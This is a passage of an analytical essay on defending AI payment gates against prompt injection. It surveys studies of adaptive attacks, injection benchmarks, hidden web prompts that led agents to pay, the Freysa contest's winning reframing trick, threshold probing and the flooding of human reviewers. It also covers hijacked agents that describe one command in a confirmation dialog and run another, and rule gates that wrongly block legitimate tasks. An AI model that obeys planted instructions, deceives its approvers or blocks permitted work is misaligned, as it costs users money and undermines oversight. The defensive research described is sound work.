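- Two defences changed the prompt, one by marking parts of the text and the other by repeating the user's task after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.
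- A model trained to resist injection went from 2 to 96 per cent.
- Of four separate filters, three failed more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent.
- One defence ran the model a second time with a different task and compared the actions. It failed 76 per cent of the time against an attacker who didn't know how it worked and 95 per cent against one who did.

They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of a selected set of scenarios, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

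Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large amounts of computing power and, when it faced a filter, the filter's confidence score after each try. A supplier's agent wouldn't have all these advantages. The researchers chose this setup to test whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. The 12 defences were prompts, training methods, filters and hidden tests, all of which depend on how a model reads text, so the results aren't evidence against a rule that compares an account number with a record.

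### Current rates

The models have improved since then. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on its safety tests of the model. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attack on Opus 5 had a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding.

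The benchmark draws on a fixed set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), so these attacks were not adaptive. In a separate Anthropic test of Opus 5 as a browsing agent, attacks succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time against the model alone and in none of 129 scenarios once Anthropic added its other safeguards.

The newest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in late 2026. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with chances of compromise within 15 attacks of 2.3 and 2.5 per cent, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super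 VL, whose weights anyone can download, did worst at 94.3 per cent. Competitors may have adapted these attacks to earlier models, but the benchmark doesn't revise them for the model it is testing.

OpenAI has built a model called GPT-Red that adapts its attacks by observing the response to each one and trying again. OpenAI trained it alongside models that were learning to resist it. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1 and could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed against only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections (attacks sent as messages rather than planted in something the model reads).

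The same model had a 20 per cent chance of failing at least once in 15 of Gray Swan's attacks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gray Swan planted its attacks in outside material and measured failure over 15 attempts. But the gap is large enough to suggest that some of Sol's resistance is specific to the attacker it trained with.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine, built by Andon Labs, in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals: it got the machine's agent to cut an item's price to 50 cents, order a new $100 item for the same amount and cancel another customer's order, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). This is one machine, but the attack is close to what a gate faces, since a petitioner can rehearse against a copy and then ask for something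 of value.

### Attacks already on the web

Not every attacker will go to that trouble. The security company Zscaler found a website that posed as software documentation and contained hidden text for AI agents. The text presented a payment of about $3 as a routine step in getting a licence key. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a test in which an agent with a simulated means of payment and no spending limit was run on 26 models. The agent paid when run on four of them: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

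OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's evidence is weaker. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, possibly from earlier schemes. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suggested that the attacker might have chosen small sums to stay within agents' spending limits. If so, a rule that only capped the amount would let the payment through, but a rule requiring an approved supplier, like the buyer's first line, would stop it.

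In a second test, the same 26 models judged a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained a hidden claim that it was the official one. GPT-5.4 accepted the claim when given other web pages but not the real DeBank site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, no model accepted the claim.

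Two errors are too few to measure how much the comparison helped, but the result fits what happened when Caper gave its model a record of a command's effects.

### What a low rate says about a gate

These results may mean that models are learning to read hostile text safely. The evidence is strong for text that contains commands. Opus 5 failed less than half as often as Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark, and Trajectory Labs' attacks on three Claude models in auto mode all failed. A fraudster who copies a known attack from the web will now usually fail against the best models. Models also range from 2 to 94 per cent on Gray Swan's tracker, so a buyer can remove much of the risk by choosing a different one.

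The other reading is that a gate needs a different test, because its petitioners can adapt. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that when 464 people attacked 13 leading models in a Gray Swan contest, every model failed at least some of the time. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, though PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in that result.

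A buyer also cannot estimate how often adaptive attacks will succeed from the success rate of fixed ones. Cisco attacked 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could adjust. From single messages to conversations, the success rate rose from 3.6 to 16.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 18.1 to 73.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell from 64.9 to 30.9 per cent for Amazon's Nova Micro, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Cisco's attackers wrote directly to the models, as a petitioner writes to a gatekeeping agent.

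For a payment gate, the second reading is more persuasive, mainly because of data injection. GPT-5.2 resisted planted commands 99.8 per cent of the time, but nearly half of the imitation records deceived it, so a good score against commands doesn't rule out a serious weakness. Newer models may resist imitation records better, but a test that contains only commands can't show it. Tests of models as judges are also less reassuring than tests of models as assistants. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports that the seven models it tested often detected fewer of 100 malicious programs when the programs contained comments meant to persuade an AI reviewer that they were harmless.

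A buyer could commission a more suitable test. Several attackers, including people, would get a copy of the gate, its written policy and the layout of its records. They would try to get the gate to approve a payment that the policy forbids, using fake records as well as commands, and would see each verdict before trying again. At least one attacker should use methods that the model's developer has never trained it to resist. The test should also include honest requests, to count false refusals.

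A good result might justify letting the model decide whether a burst pipe is an emergency, if the buyer could afford an occasional wrong payment. But it wouldn't justify letting the model check the account number, which line 2 already does without using the letter.

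## What rules miss and what they wrongly block

Checking line 2 of the buyer's policy only requires comparing two account numbers. Critics of fixed rules object that much of a real policy doesn't reduce to such comparisons. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) splits the airline policy from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that LeanGuard's developers also used, into 43 requirements. Code could check only 14 of them from the requested action alone. The other 29 depend on other information, such as whether the customer agreed after hearing the price.

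That count overstates the problem for a gate that can consult records. By Kang and colleagues' labels, 10 of the 29 need only a look-up, such as checking whether a flight has already left. The other 19 depend at least partly on what the customer and the agent said to each other. Some of those could also be recorded, since a customer can confirm a booking by clicking a button. Others are harder to record, such as the requirement to confirm the facts of a complaint before offering compensation.

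### Where the payment policy goes wrong

The buyer's six lines omit some cases. Suppose the supplier's agent sends the same $8,000 invoice twice, and the purchase order is still open because more goods are on their way. No line checks whether the buyer has already paid an invoice, and line 6 applies only above $10,000, so the gate pays twice. An omission can also make the gate refuse an honest supplier. If the supplier delivers straight to a building site, the warehouse issues no receipt, line 3 fails, and the supplier has to wait until somebody works out why.

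Whoever writes the code can also mistranslate the written policy. The guidance the buyer adopted allows early payment only if it is in the buyer's interest and one of the listed grounds applies. Line 5 checks the grounds but not the buyer's interest, so a small business could collect $9,000 one month before it is due, even in a week when the buyer needs the cash for wages.

The word "emergency" causes a different kind of failure because someone has to judge what counts as one. Line 5 relies on an employee's claim that a burst pipe is an emergency, so if the employee is mistaken, the code will act on the mistake.

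The buyer can add a rule for a missing case once somebody notices it, and can find many errors in translating the policy into code by testing. But testing can't turn "genuine emergency" into a field the code can check. The buyer can only choose whose judgment the code should rely on, which could be a model's.

### Turning prose into rules

Few organisations have someone who can write their whole policy as code, so several research groups use a language model to translate it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a four-step compiler of this kind and, unusually, reports how many mistakes it makes.

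1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A model reads each clause and proposes rules of the form "block when…". It chooses the condition from a fixed list that a person has prepared, and names the actions that the rule covers. The model does this five times.
3. Code compares each proposed rule with the available actions and the fields they take. It repairs or rejects rules that cannot work, and drops those that appeared in only a minority of the five runs.
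4. Code writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a log of every repair.

Like LeanGuard, the finished gate uses no model and ignores an agent's claims. It takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages.

The third step was essential. A shop's policy required the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every action before authentication, including the two look-ups the agent needed to authenticate the customer. That rule would have stalled every conversation, so the code exempted the two look-ups. Another proposed rule would have required a customer's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status.

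The code repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop because of faults like these. Most of the rest were duplicates, which left 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate batch of proposals, 8 of the compiler's 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 shop rules could not function. A stronger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake.

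These checks show that a rule can operate, but not that it matches the meaning of the policy clause. A telephone company's policy was to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiled rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the policy allows them, but it passed every check in the third step.

Yu and colleagues caught this one by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that the benchmark had scored as successes. The buyer could test a rule the same way on last year's invoices. If it would have refused nearly every payment that went well, it is probably backwards.

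Replay is much less useful for a rule that is only sometimes wrong. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers move to a better cabin. The compiled rule blocked both, causing at least four false refusals in a sample of 109. Yu and colleagues scored the compiler against a separate set of rules they had written by hand, but those rules contained the same error, so the scoring could not reveal it. A language model that reviewed the refusals, given the whole policy, caught three of the four and misread the policy in the same way on the fourth.

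### What the compiled rules let through

Without a gate, 66.3 per cent of the airline agent's changes broke a clause in the hand-written rules, compared with 2.6 per cent under the compiled rules. For the shop, the share fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself.

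A banking test in AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, shows how an error in translating a written policy into code can cost money. The policy allowed a payment only if the account holder had asked for the change and had either named the recipient or paid them before. The code treated any payment to a familiar recipient as one the account holder had asked for.

The gate refused every payment to an attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacks, the agent responded to the planted text by paying someone in the account's history, and the gate allowed it. With a different model running the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks and cost the account holder $41,250. Four of those payments, of $10,000 each, came in a single task in which the user had only asked a question.

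### A compiler that also checks meaning

Mondl and colleagues try to check the meaning of the rules as well as their form. Code first turns the agent's tool definitions into a schema that lists the actions and their fields. A model then writes rules in Cedar from the agent's instructions and the policy documents. Cedar's tools check the syntax and the match with the schema, and look for rules that contradict each other or can never apply. A second model compares the rules with the instructions and documents and scores them against a rubric. The first model then revises its rules in response to both checks.

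The checks by Cedar's tools are reliable within their scope. But a model still judges whether the rules match the prose, and nothing in the process proves that judgment correct.

Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar rules by replaying recorded sessions of agents that work with patients' medical records. The policy for these agents has 88 rules, 23 of which another team had coded by hand. Among sessions in which the agent tried to change a record, the Cedar rules would have blocked 253 of 259 from ordinary tasks and all 99 from tasks designed to provoke violations.

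They present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones. They may be right, because the ordinary sessions could also have broken the policy. The two rules that applied most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before changing anything. But nobody counted how many of the blocks were correct, and a gate that blocked every change would have scored slightly higher. Mondl and colleagues themselves warn that developers will switch off a gate that gets in the way too often.

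### Legitimate requests that look like attacks

A faithfully translated rule can still block useful work. Yu and colleagues ran compiled rules on all four kinds of work in AgentDojo, with these results.

| Kind of work | Attacks that succeeded: no gate | With rules | Ordinary tasks completed: no gate | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
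| Email, files and calendar | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messages | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses on travel and banking are small enough to be due to chance, but the loss on Slack is much larger. Most of the rules allow an action only if the user named its target, such as a recipient or a web address. A Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted. The agent finds the link by reading messages, which is also how it would find an attacker's link, so the rule blocks both. In one banking task, the gate blocked the payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

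Yu and colleagues conclude that no tuning will stop this rule from blocking some legitimate tasks. A payment gate can avoid much of this wrongful blocking if it checks another source it can trust, such as the buyer's list of suppliers and their accounts. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could get into an account's history by sending it a small payment first, which AgentDojo's attacks can't do. The researchers also wrote these four policies themselves, and revised the banking one after seeing it block ordinary tasks.

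Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, found a similar cost with a different kind of rule. Their agent acts by writing a short program in Haskell. Before the program runs, a type checker tests whether it uses each value and operation only where the language's rules allow, and rejects it as unsafe if it doesn't. For Slack tasks, further checks lower the agent's privileges to those of whatever source it has just read, so an agent that has read a stranger's web page can do only what the stranger could.

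Without this policy, all the models Zhou and colleagues tried resisted all 105 of the benchmark's ordinary attacks, so they simulated the worst case to measure what the policy adds. Whenever part of the agent read an attacker's text, their software replaced that part's task with the text, so that it carried out the attacker's instruction. The table gives counts out of 735 for each model.

| Model | Injections resisted: no policy | With policy | Tasks completed: no policy | With policy |
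|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

For Opus 4.7, the policy stopped 310 injections that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also prevented 172 tasks from being completed. This is strong evidence that such rules hold even after a model has been completely taken over. The comparison is between a policy and no policy, so it doesn't show how a model gate would have done. Zhou and colleagues suggest using strict rules as a filter and having a person review whatever the rules refuse, so that a false refusal delays the user's task but doesn't end it.

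### The same actions judged by a rule and a model

Yu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a rule and a model when they checked their own scoring. They had used hand-written rules to decide which of the agents' actions broke the airline's and the shop's policies. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 of the same actions. When it worked from the clauses that the rules covered, it returned a verdict on 159 and agreed with the rules on only about half of them, roughly what chance would produce.

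Yu and colleagues went through the 77 disagreements with the help of the recorded data.

- In 30, the model had a fact wrong. For example, it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline for cancellation.
- In 3, the rules had missed a violation.
- In 43, the policy allowed more than one reading, for example on whether a single "yes" from the customer covers several changes.
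- They could not settle the remaining one.

When the model worked from the whole policy, it also flagged 14 actions that the rules had passed, under clauses that no rule covered. In this sample, the rules did better on dates and sums, and the model noticed omissions. The sample deliberately included many suspected violations, so these numbers aren't error rates for ordinary traffic. Newer models may also make fewer factual mistakes.

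### Gates in live conversations

Kang and colleagues compared a rule and a model on the same airline tasks while the conversations were running. The two gates could receive different requests, because an agent changes what it asks for after a refusal. The rule-based gate, ToolGuard, is code that a model generates from the policy. It can look things up in the airline's records but can't read the conversation. Their own gate, PolicyGuard, is a model that receives the conversation, the policy and a checklist. When it blocks an action, it tells the agent what is missing.

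The agent should have refused the customer in 24 of the 50 tasks and made a change in the other 26. The table counts the tasks it got right in all four attempts.

| Agent | Should refuse (24): no gate | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | Should act (26): no gate | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 24 | 24 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 19 | 24 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

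ToolGuard made the agents refuse more reliably, but with Sonnet 4.6 it reduced the number of legitimate changes the agent reliably completed from 13 to 5. PolicyGuard improved refusals without this reduction.

Kang and colleagues explain this with a theorem about missing information. Let A be the requested action, H everything that happened before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the action complies with the policy. If a gate receives only A, its squared error is larger than that of an ideal gate with the full history by at least

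E[Var(p(H, A) | A)],

which is the average amount by which p varies among the histories that lead to the same request. Suppose half of all requests to pay a certain invoice come after a manager has approved it and half come before. A gate that receives only the request will be wrong half the time, whatever it does. A gate that also looks up the approval can always be right.

The theorem is about what information a gate receives, so it applies to models as well as rules. Kang and colleagues tested a version of their model gate that worked from the policy text alone and could not see the conversation. With that gate, the agent completed none of the legitimate changes in 104 attempts.

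NOMOS's rules do use part of the conversation, because they check whether the customer has confirmed a change. Yu and colleagues built their own version of Kang and colleagues' model gate and compared it with their rules on the airline tasks. The agent succeeded in 47.6 per cent of attempts with the rules and 47.2 per cent with the model. It succeeded in all five attempts on 32 per cent of tasks with the rules and 38 per cent with the model, a difference that could be due to chance. The model gate made the average conversation take 74 per cent longer. When they replaced it with a model that ran on their own machines, the share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded fell to 16 per cent.

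Much of ToolGuard's disadvantage, then, probably came from limits on what its code could read. But the two experiments used different agents, and each team tested its own system against a rival's.

Neither comparison involved a petitioner trying to deceive the gate. Kang and colleagues tried three deceptions on PolicyGuard, but they compared it with having no gate, not with a rule. When customers falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, the number of tasks in which the agent reliably refused fell from all 24 to 21. Without a gate, it was 18 with or without the false claim. When the researchers planted a note in the airline's data saying that a request was "pre-approved", 2 of 96 changes got through, compared with 11 of 96 without a gate. Neither of the two followed the note's instruction. The claimed approval did the most damage, which fits the earlier evidence that models give too much weight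 to unchecked claims.

### Training a model to enforce a policy

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave several models the same proposed actions to judge against synthetic policies, including spending limits, forbidden hours and a requirement for two approvals. In half of the 1,070 main test cases, the agent's proposed action violated the policy.

They also trained one model, Qwen3-14B, as the gate. In each of ten rounds, an attacking model wrote new requests, an agent turned them into actions, and the gate learned from labelled examples that included its own mistakes.

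| Model gate | Cases with a violation let through | Legitimate cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The trained model let through the fewest violations, partly by being stricter. Its d′, which measures how well a model separates violations from legitimate requests, is about 2.8, close to Haiku's 2.9. On a smaller test with less familiar scenarios, the trained model beat Haiku on both kinds of error. In a trial with simulated tools, training cut the share of violations let through from 20 to 2 per cent, but the share of legitimate requests the model blocked rose by about 13 percentage points.

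Shang and colleagues didn't include a fixed rule in this comparison, although they had code that could have served as one. They used the code to help label the cases, and kept only those on which it gave a definite answer. Some of that code may have needed information that a gate wouldn't have in time. Still, an 8 per cent failure rate on spending limits and forbidden hours counts against using a model to check them. Shang and colleagues recommend their trained gate for policies that nobody has turned into code, and say that complete code checks can be used directly where they exist. Their results don't measure how well a model would judge an emergency.

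### What the errors cost

Rules tend to refuse too much and models to approve too much, so the better gate depends on what each error costs and how many petitioners are dishonest. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false approval costs the buyer $40,000 and a false refusal costs $200 because an employee corrects it the next day. A model gate approves 7 per cent of dishonest petitions and refuses 0.4 per cent of honest ones, while a rule approves 1 per cent and refuses 15 per cent.

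If p is the share of petitions that are hostile, the average loss per petition is

model: 0.07 × 40,000 × p + 0.004 × 200 × (1 − p) = 2,800p + 0.8(1 − p)

rule: 0.01 × 40,000 × p + 0.15 × 200 × (1 − p) = 400p + 30(1 − p).

The model and the rule cost the same when 2,400p = 29.2(1 − p), where p is the share of petitions that are hostile. That share is about 1.2 per cent. The model is cheaper below it, and the rule is cheaper above it.

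| Hostile petitions | Average loss with the model | Average loss with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $14.80 | $31.85 |
| 1.2% | $34.39 | $34.44 |
| 5% | $140.76 | $48.50 |

The share of hostile petitions at which the rule becomes cheaper than the model depends heavily on the error rates. If skilled liars get 60 per cent of their petitions past the model, the rule becomes cheaper once about 1 petition in 800 is hostile. The calculation also leaves out repeat attempts, which a refused attacker may make. The buyer can also improve the rule. Suppose most of its false refusals come from deliveries to building sites, and a new line that accepts a site manager's receipt cuts the false refusal rate from 15 to 3 per cent. The rule is then cheaper whenever more than about 0.2 per cent of petitions are hostile.

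The size of the payment matters just as much. If a false approval costs only $2,500 and the other figures stay as in the first calculation, the model is cheaper until about 16 per cent of petitions are hostile. With these figures, a buyer who expects about 2 per cent of petitions to be hostile should use the model for the $2,500 invoices and the rule for the $40,000 ones.

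## What repeated requests do to each kind of gate

The cost comparison between the model and the rule assumed that each petitioner asks once. But an agent can respond to a refusal by rewriting its letter and asking again within seconds, at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

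| Chance per attempt | 3 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 33.2% | 86.7% |

Making the gate five times as reliable only means that the petitioner needs about five times as many attempts.

In the earlier calculation, the rule became cheaper than the model once about 1.2 per cent of petitions were hostile. If every hostile petitioner makes ten independent attempts instead of one, the chance that the model wrongly approves at least one of them rises from 7 to 52 per cent. The rule is then cheaper once one petitioner in 700 is hostile, provided its error rate stays at 1 per cent.

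### Attempts that are not independent

A model may refuse one kind of request every time, however often the petitioner repeats it. Suppose it always refuses 99 per cent of the bad requests it might receive and approves the other 1 per cent half the time. Its average error rate is 0.5 per cent. But a petitioner that picks one of these requests at random and sends it a hundred times will succeed only about 1 per cent of the time, not 39.4. In general, if θ is the chance that the gate approves a particular request, and θ varies between requests, the chance of success after k tries of one request is

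1 − E[(1 − θ)ᵏ],

which is never more than the first formula gives for the average θ.

Dependence can also help the petitioner, because a wording that works at one gate may work at every gate built on the same model. Suppose 1,000 buyers use the same model with the same instructions, each buyer considers only one request, and one wording in 200 succeeds with all of them. The petitioner tries a new wording on each buyer until one works, then reuses it. On average, about 800 of the 1,000 buyers will pay. If the buyers' decisions were independent, about five would. A petitioner with its own copy of the model could search in private and send buyers only a wording that works.

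A rule gives identical requests identical answers as long as its records stay the same, so repetition alone gains nothing. A petitioner can still find the rule's limits by varying the request. Line 6 of the buyer's policy requires a second approval above $10,000. A supplier that knew only that the threshold was below $50,000 could find it to within $100 by submitting nine invoices, each chosen to halve the remaining range. It could then avoid the second approval by billing in smaller amounts, unless the rule adds them up. Probing line 2 is much less useful, because the only account number that would pass is the supplier's own.

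### The Freysa contest

In November 2024, a public contest invited people to try repeatedly to get Freysa, an AI agent, to release a cryptocurrency prize it controlled. Freysa had instructions never to release the money. Anyone could pay to send it a message. The first message cost $10, the price rose by 0.78 per cent with each one, and 70 per cent of the fees went into the prize. By the time somebody won, 195 players had made 482 attempts and the prize was worth $47,316.05, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024).

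Some players posed as security auditors or appealed to trust between people and machines. The winner falsely told Freysa that its function for releasing money was for accepting it, and then offered a donation rather than asking Freysa to break its rule. Freysa approved the supposed donation and sent the winner the whole prize. As Willison pointed out, Freysa's instructions and source code were public, so players could have rehearsed on a copy.

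One success in 482 doesn't mean that Freysa had an error rate of 0.2 per cent, because the players tried different ideas and, according to ForkLog, all the earlier messages also influenced Freysa's replies. The winning message might have worked on the first day, and some of the others might have failed even if sent 482 times. The organisers later ran a similar second round, which a player won "in a similar way", according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. That suggests the weakness remained despite the publicity, although the article gives no details of the second attack.

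Newer models may well resist this particular message. But a policy of never paying doesn't need a model, and Freysa could lose the money only because its organisers let the model's decision trigger the transfer.

### Four rule-based checks and two real models

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared defences that rely on a model with checks in ordinary code. They gave an agent 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools, for jobs such as sending email, changing a configuration and adjusting industrial equipment. The material the agent read contained an attacker's instruction. They tested four rule-based checks, which they call monitors:

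- a list of permitted tools
- simple checks on the details of each action, such as the recipient of an email
- hardened versions of those checks, written to recognise disguised details
- a task-bound monitor, which allows only the actions that the user's request authorises and stops confidential data from leaving.

They ran the tasks on two small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and attacked each model 156 times for every defence. The table shows how often the attacker achieved its goal.

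| Defence | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Warning, with untrusted text marked | 42% | 40% |
| Marked text and a model that looks for attacks | 10% | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on details | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened checks on details | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1% | 8% |

With the task-bound monitor in place, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's action in 64 per cent of runs and the larger one in 84 per cent. The monitor blocked nearly all of these actions. Every attack that got through involved the same task, in which the agent had to write a report and the attacker wanted the report to misstate a pressure reading. The user had authorised the report, and the monitor could not check whether it was true. A payment rule likewise cannot check whether an entry in the warehouse's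 records is true.

Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's failure rate is low partly because they used its own list of permitted actions to decide whether an attack had succeeded. A real buyer has no such perfect list. The defence that marked untrusted text and used the agent's own model, with a separate prompt, to look for attacks also did well, and stopped every attack on the larger model.

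Aljumaily and colleagues then estimated what would happen if an attacker chose the most effective kind of attack against each defence and tried it ten times.

| Defence | 1.5B: one try | Ten tries | 7B: one try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 67% | 91% | 77% | 85% |
| Warning, with untrusted text marked | 52% | 84% | 44% | 60% |
| Marked text and a model that looks for attacks | 21% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
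| Task-bound monitor | 4% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The estimated chance that at least one of ten attempts on the larger model succeeds is only 60 per cent, because some tasks were easy to attack and others seemed impossible. If every attempt had the same 44 per cent chance, the figure would be more than 99 per cent. With the task-bound monitor, the larger model failed every time on one task in thirteen and never on the rest, so further attempts made no difference.

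These figures are calculated from each task's success rate, not observed from attackers who tried ten times. Each task had only twelve runs per defence, spread over several kinds of attack, and the calculation treats a task with no successes as unbreakable, so the zeros are too optimistic. Zero successes in 156 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of about 2 per cent, and at that rate at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 18 per cent of the time. The attacks also came from a fixed set, whereas attackers who revised their wording defeated most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested.

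### What the simulation assumes

Most of the paper's results on persistence come from a simulation. Apart from an adjustment for each task, the simulated model obeys the attacker with probability

σ(a + bs − δ),

where s is the strength of the attack, δ is the protection from the defence, a and b are constants, and σ converts any number into a probability. For the adaptive attacker, Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that s grows and δ shrinks with repeated attempts. With their default constants, an attack of strength 0 against a warning in the prompt succeeds 7 per cent of the time. If the strength rose to 5 and the protection disappeared, it would succeed 98 per cent of the time.

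Given up to 25 attempts, the simulated attacker beat every combination of model-based defences 100 per cent of the time and the task-bound monitor 8 per cent of the time. The monitor allowed no severe actions, such as changing an equipment setting, even when the attacker controlled the model completely.

The 100 per cent follows from the assumption that each failure brings the attacker closer to success and never shows that this kind of attack is hopeless. The monitor's result also depends on a complete policy. When the simulation left out each rule with 20 per cent probability, the average harm from a fully controlled model rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 10.

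Aljumaily and colleagues checked the formula against the smaller Qwen model, using six attacks ranked by supposed strength. The model obeyed 4, 21, 50, 4, 0 and 4 per cent of the time. The best attack claimed that the document's owner required the action, while an urgent system notice, which was supposed to be stronger, almost never worked. They concluded that their formula was wrong for this model. However, an attacker who knew the best wording would have a 50 per cent chance each time, so a few attempts would usually succeed even if repetition did not erode the model's resistance.

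The simulation's results on probing are more convincing, because the checks and the disguised requests were real code. The simple and hardened checks each let through 15 per cent of single, ordinary attempts. When an attacker varied the details over 25 attempts and remembered which versions had been rejected, the simple checks failed 85 per cent of the time and the hardened ones 31 per cent. So a badly written rule can also fail under repeated attempts, and a test that makes only one attempt per request won't reveal this.

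### Flooding a person with requests

Many gates refer difficult cases to a person. In the simulation, a fresh reviewer catches 90 per cent of bad requests. That share falls when many legitimate requests also need review. Each earlier request from the attacker also lowers it by 7 per cent of its current value, so ten earlier requests alone reduce it to 44 per cent.

When a person reviewed requests without a monitor, a fully controlled model obtained a severe action in every simulated episode. Removing both effects on the reviewer lowered the rate only to 92.6 per cent. A reviewer who never tires but misses one bad request in ten will still approve at least one of 25 bad requests about 93 per cent of the time.

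Aljumaily and colleagues propose an approval budget as a remedy, with code that refuses everything after a fixed number of referrals. Severe actions occurred in 17 per cent of episodes with a budget of one, 37 per cent with a budget of two and 98 per cent with a budget of eight. People were more useful behind the task-bound monitor, where they could catch some of the false reports that the monitor had to permit.

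No real reviewers took part in any of this. The assumed 90 per cent is generous, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session.

A reviewer also needs an accurate description of what they are approving. Coding agents often write the text in their own confirmation dialogs, so a hijacked agent can describe a harmless command and run a different one. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) presents a prototype in which code separate from the agent describes the actual command and makes the approval valid only for that command. If the code can't interpret a command, it reports this and prompts the user.

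Weng tested the prototype on two public collections of commands, without human subjects. Of 1,330 commands that abuse ordinary tools, it let 10.0 per cent through without asking anyone. Of 28,798 normal commands, it marked 87.0 per cent as impossible to inspect, and it would have asked the user about 95.9 per cent in all. Both problems stem from the prototype's list of trusted tools. Lengthening the list reduces the number of questions but lets more abuses through. An attacker who knows the list doesn't need repeated attempts, because he can start with a command that always passes. The user would be asked about nearly every command, and people stop reading questions that come that often.

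### The maintainer who refused

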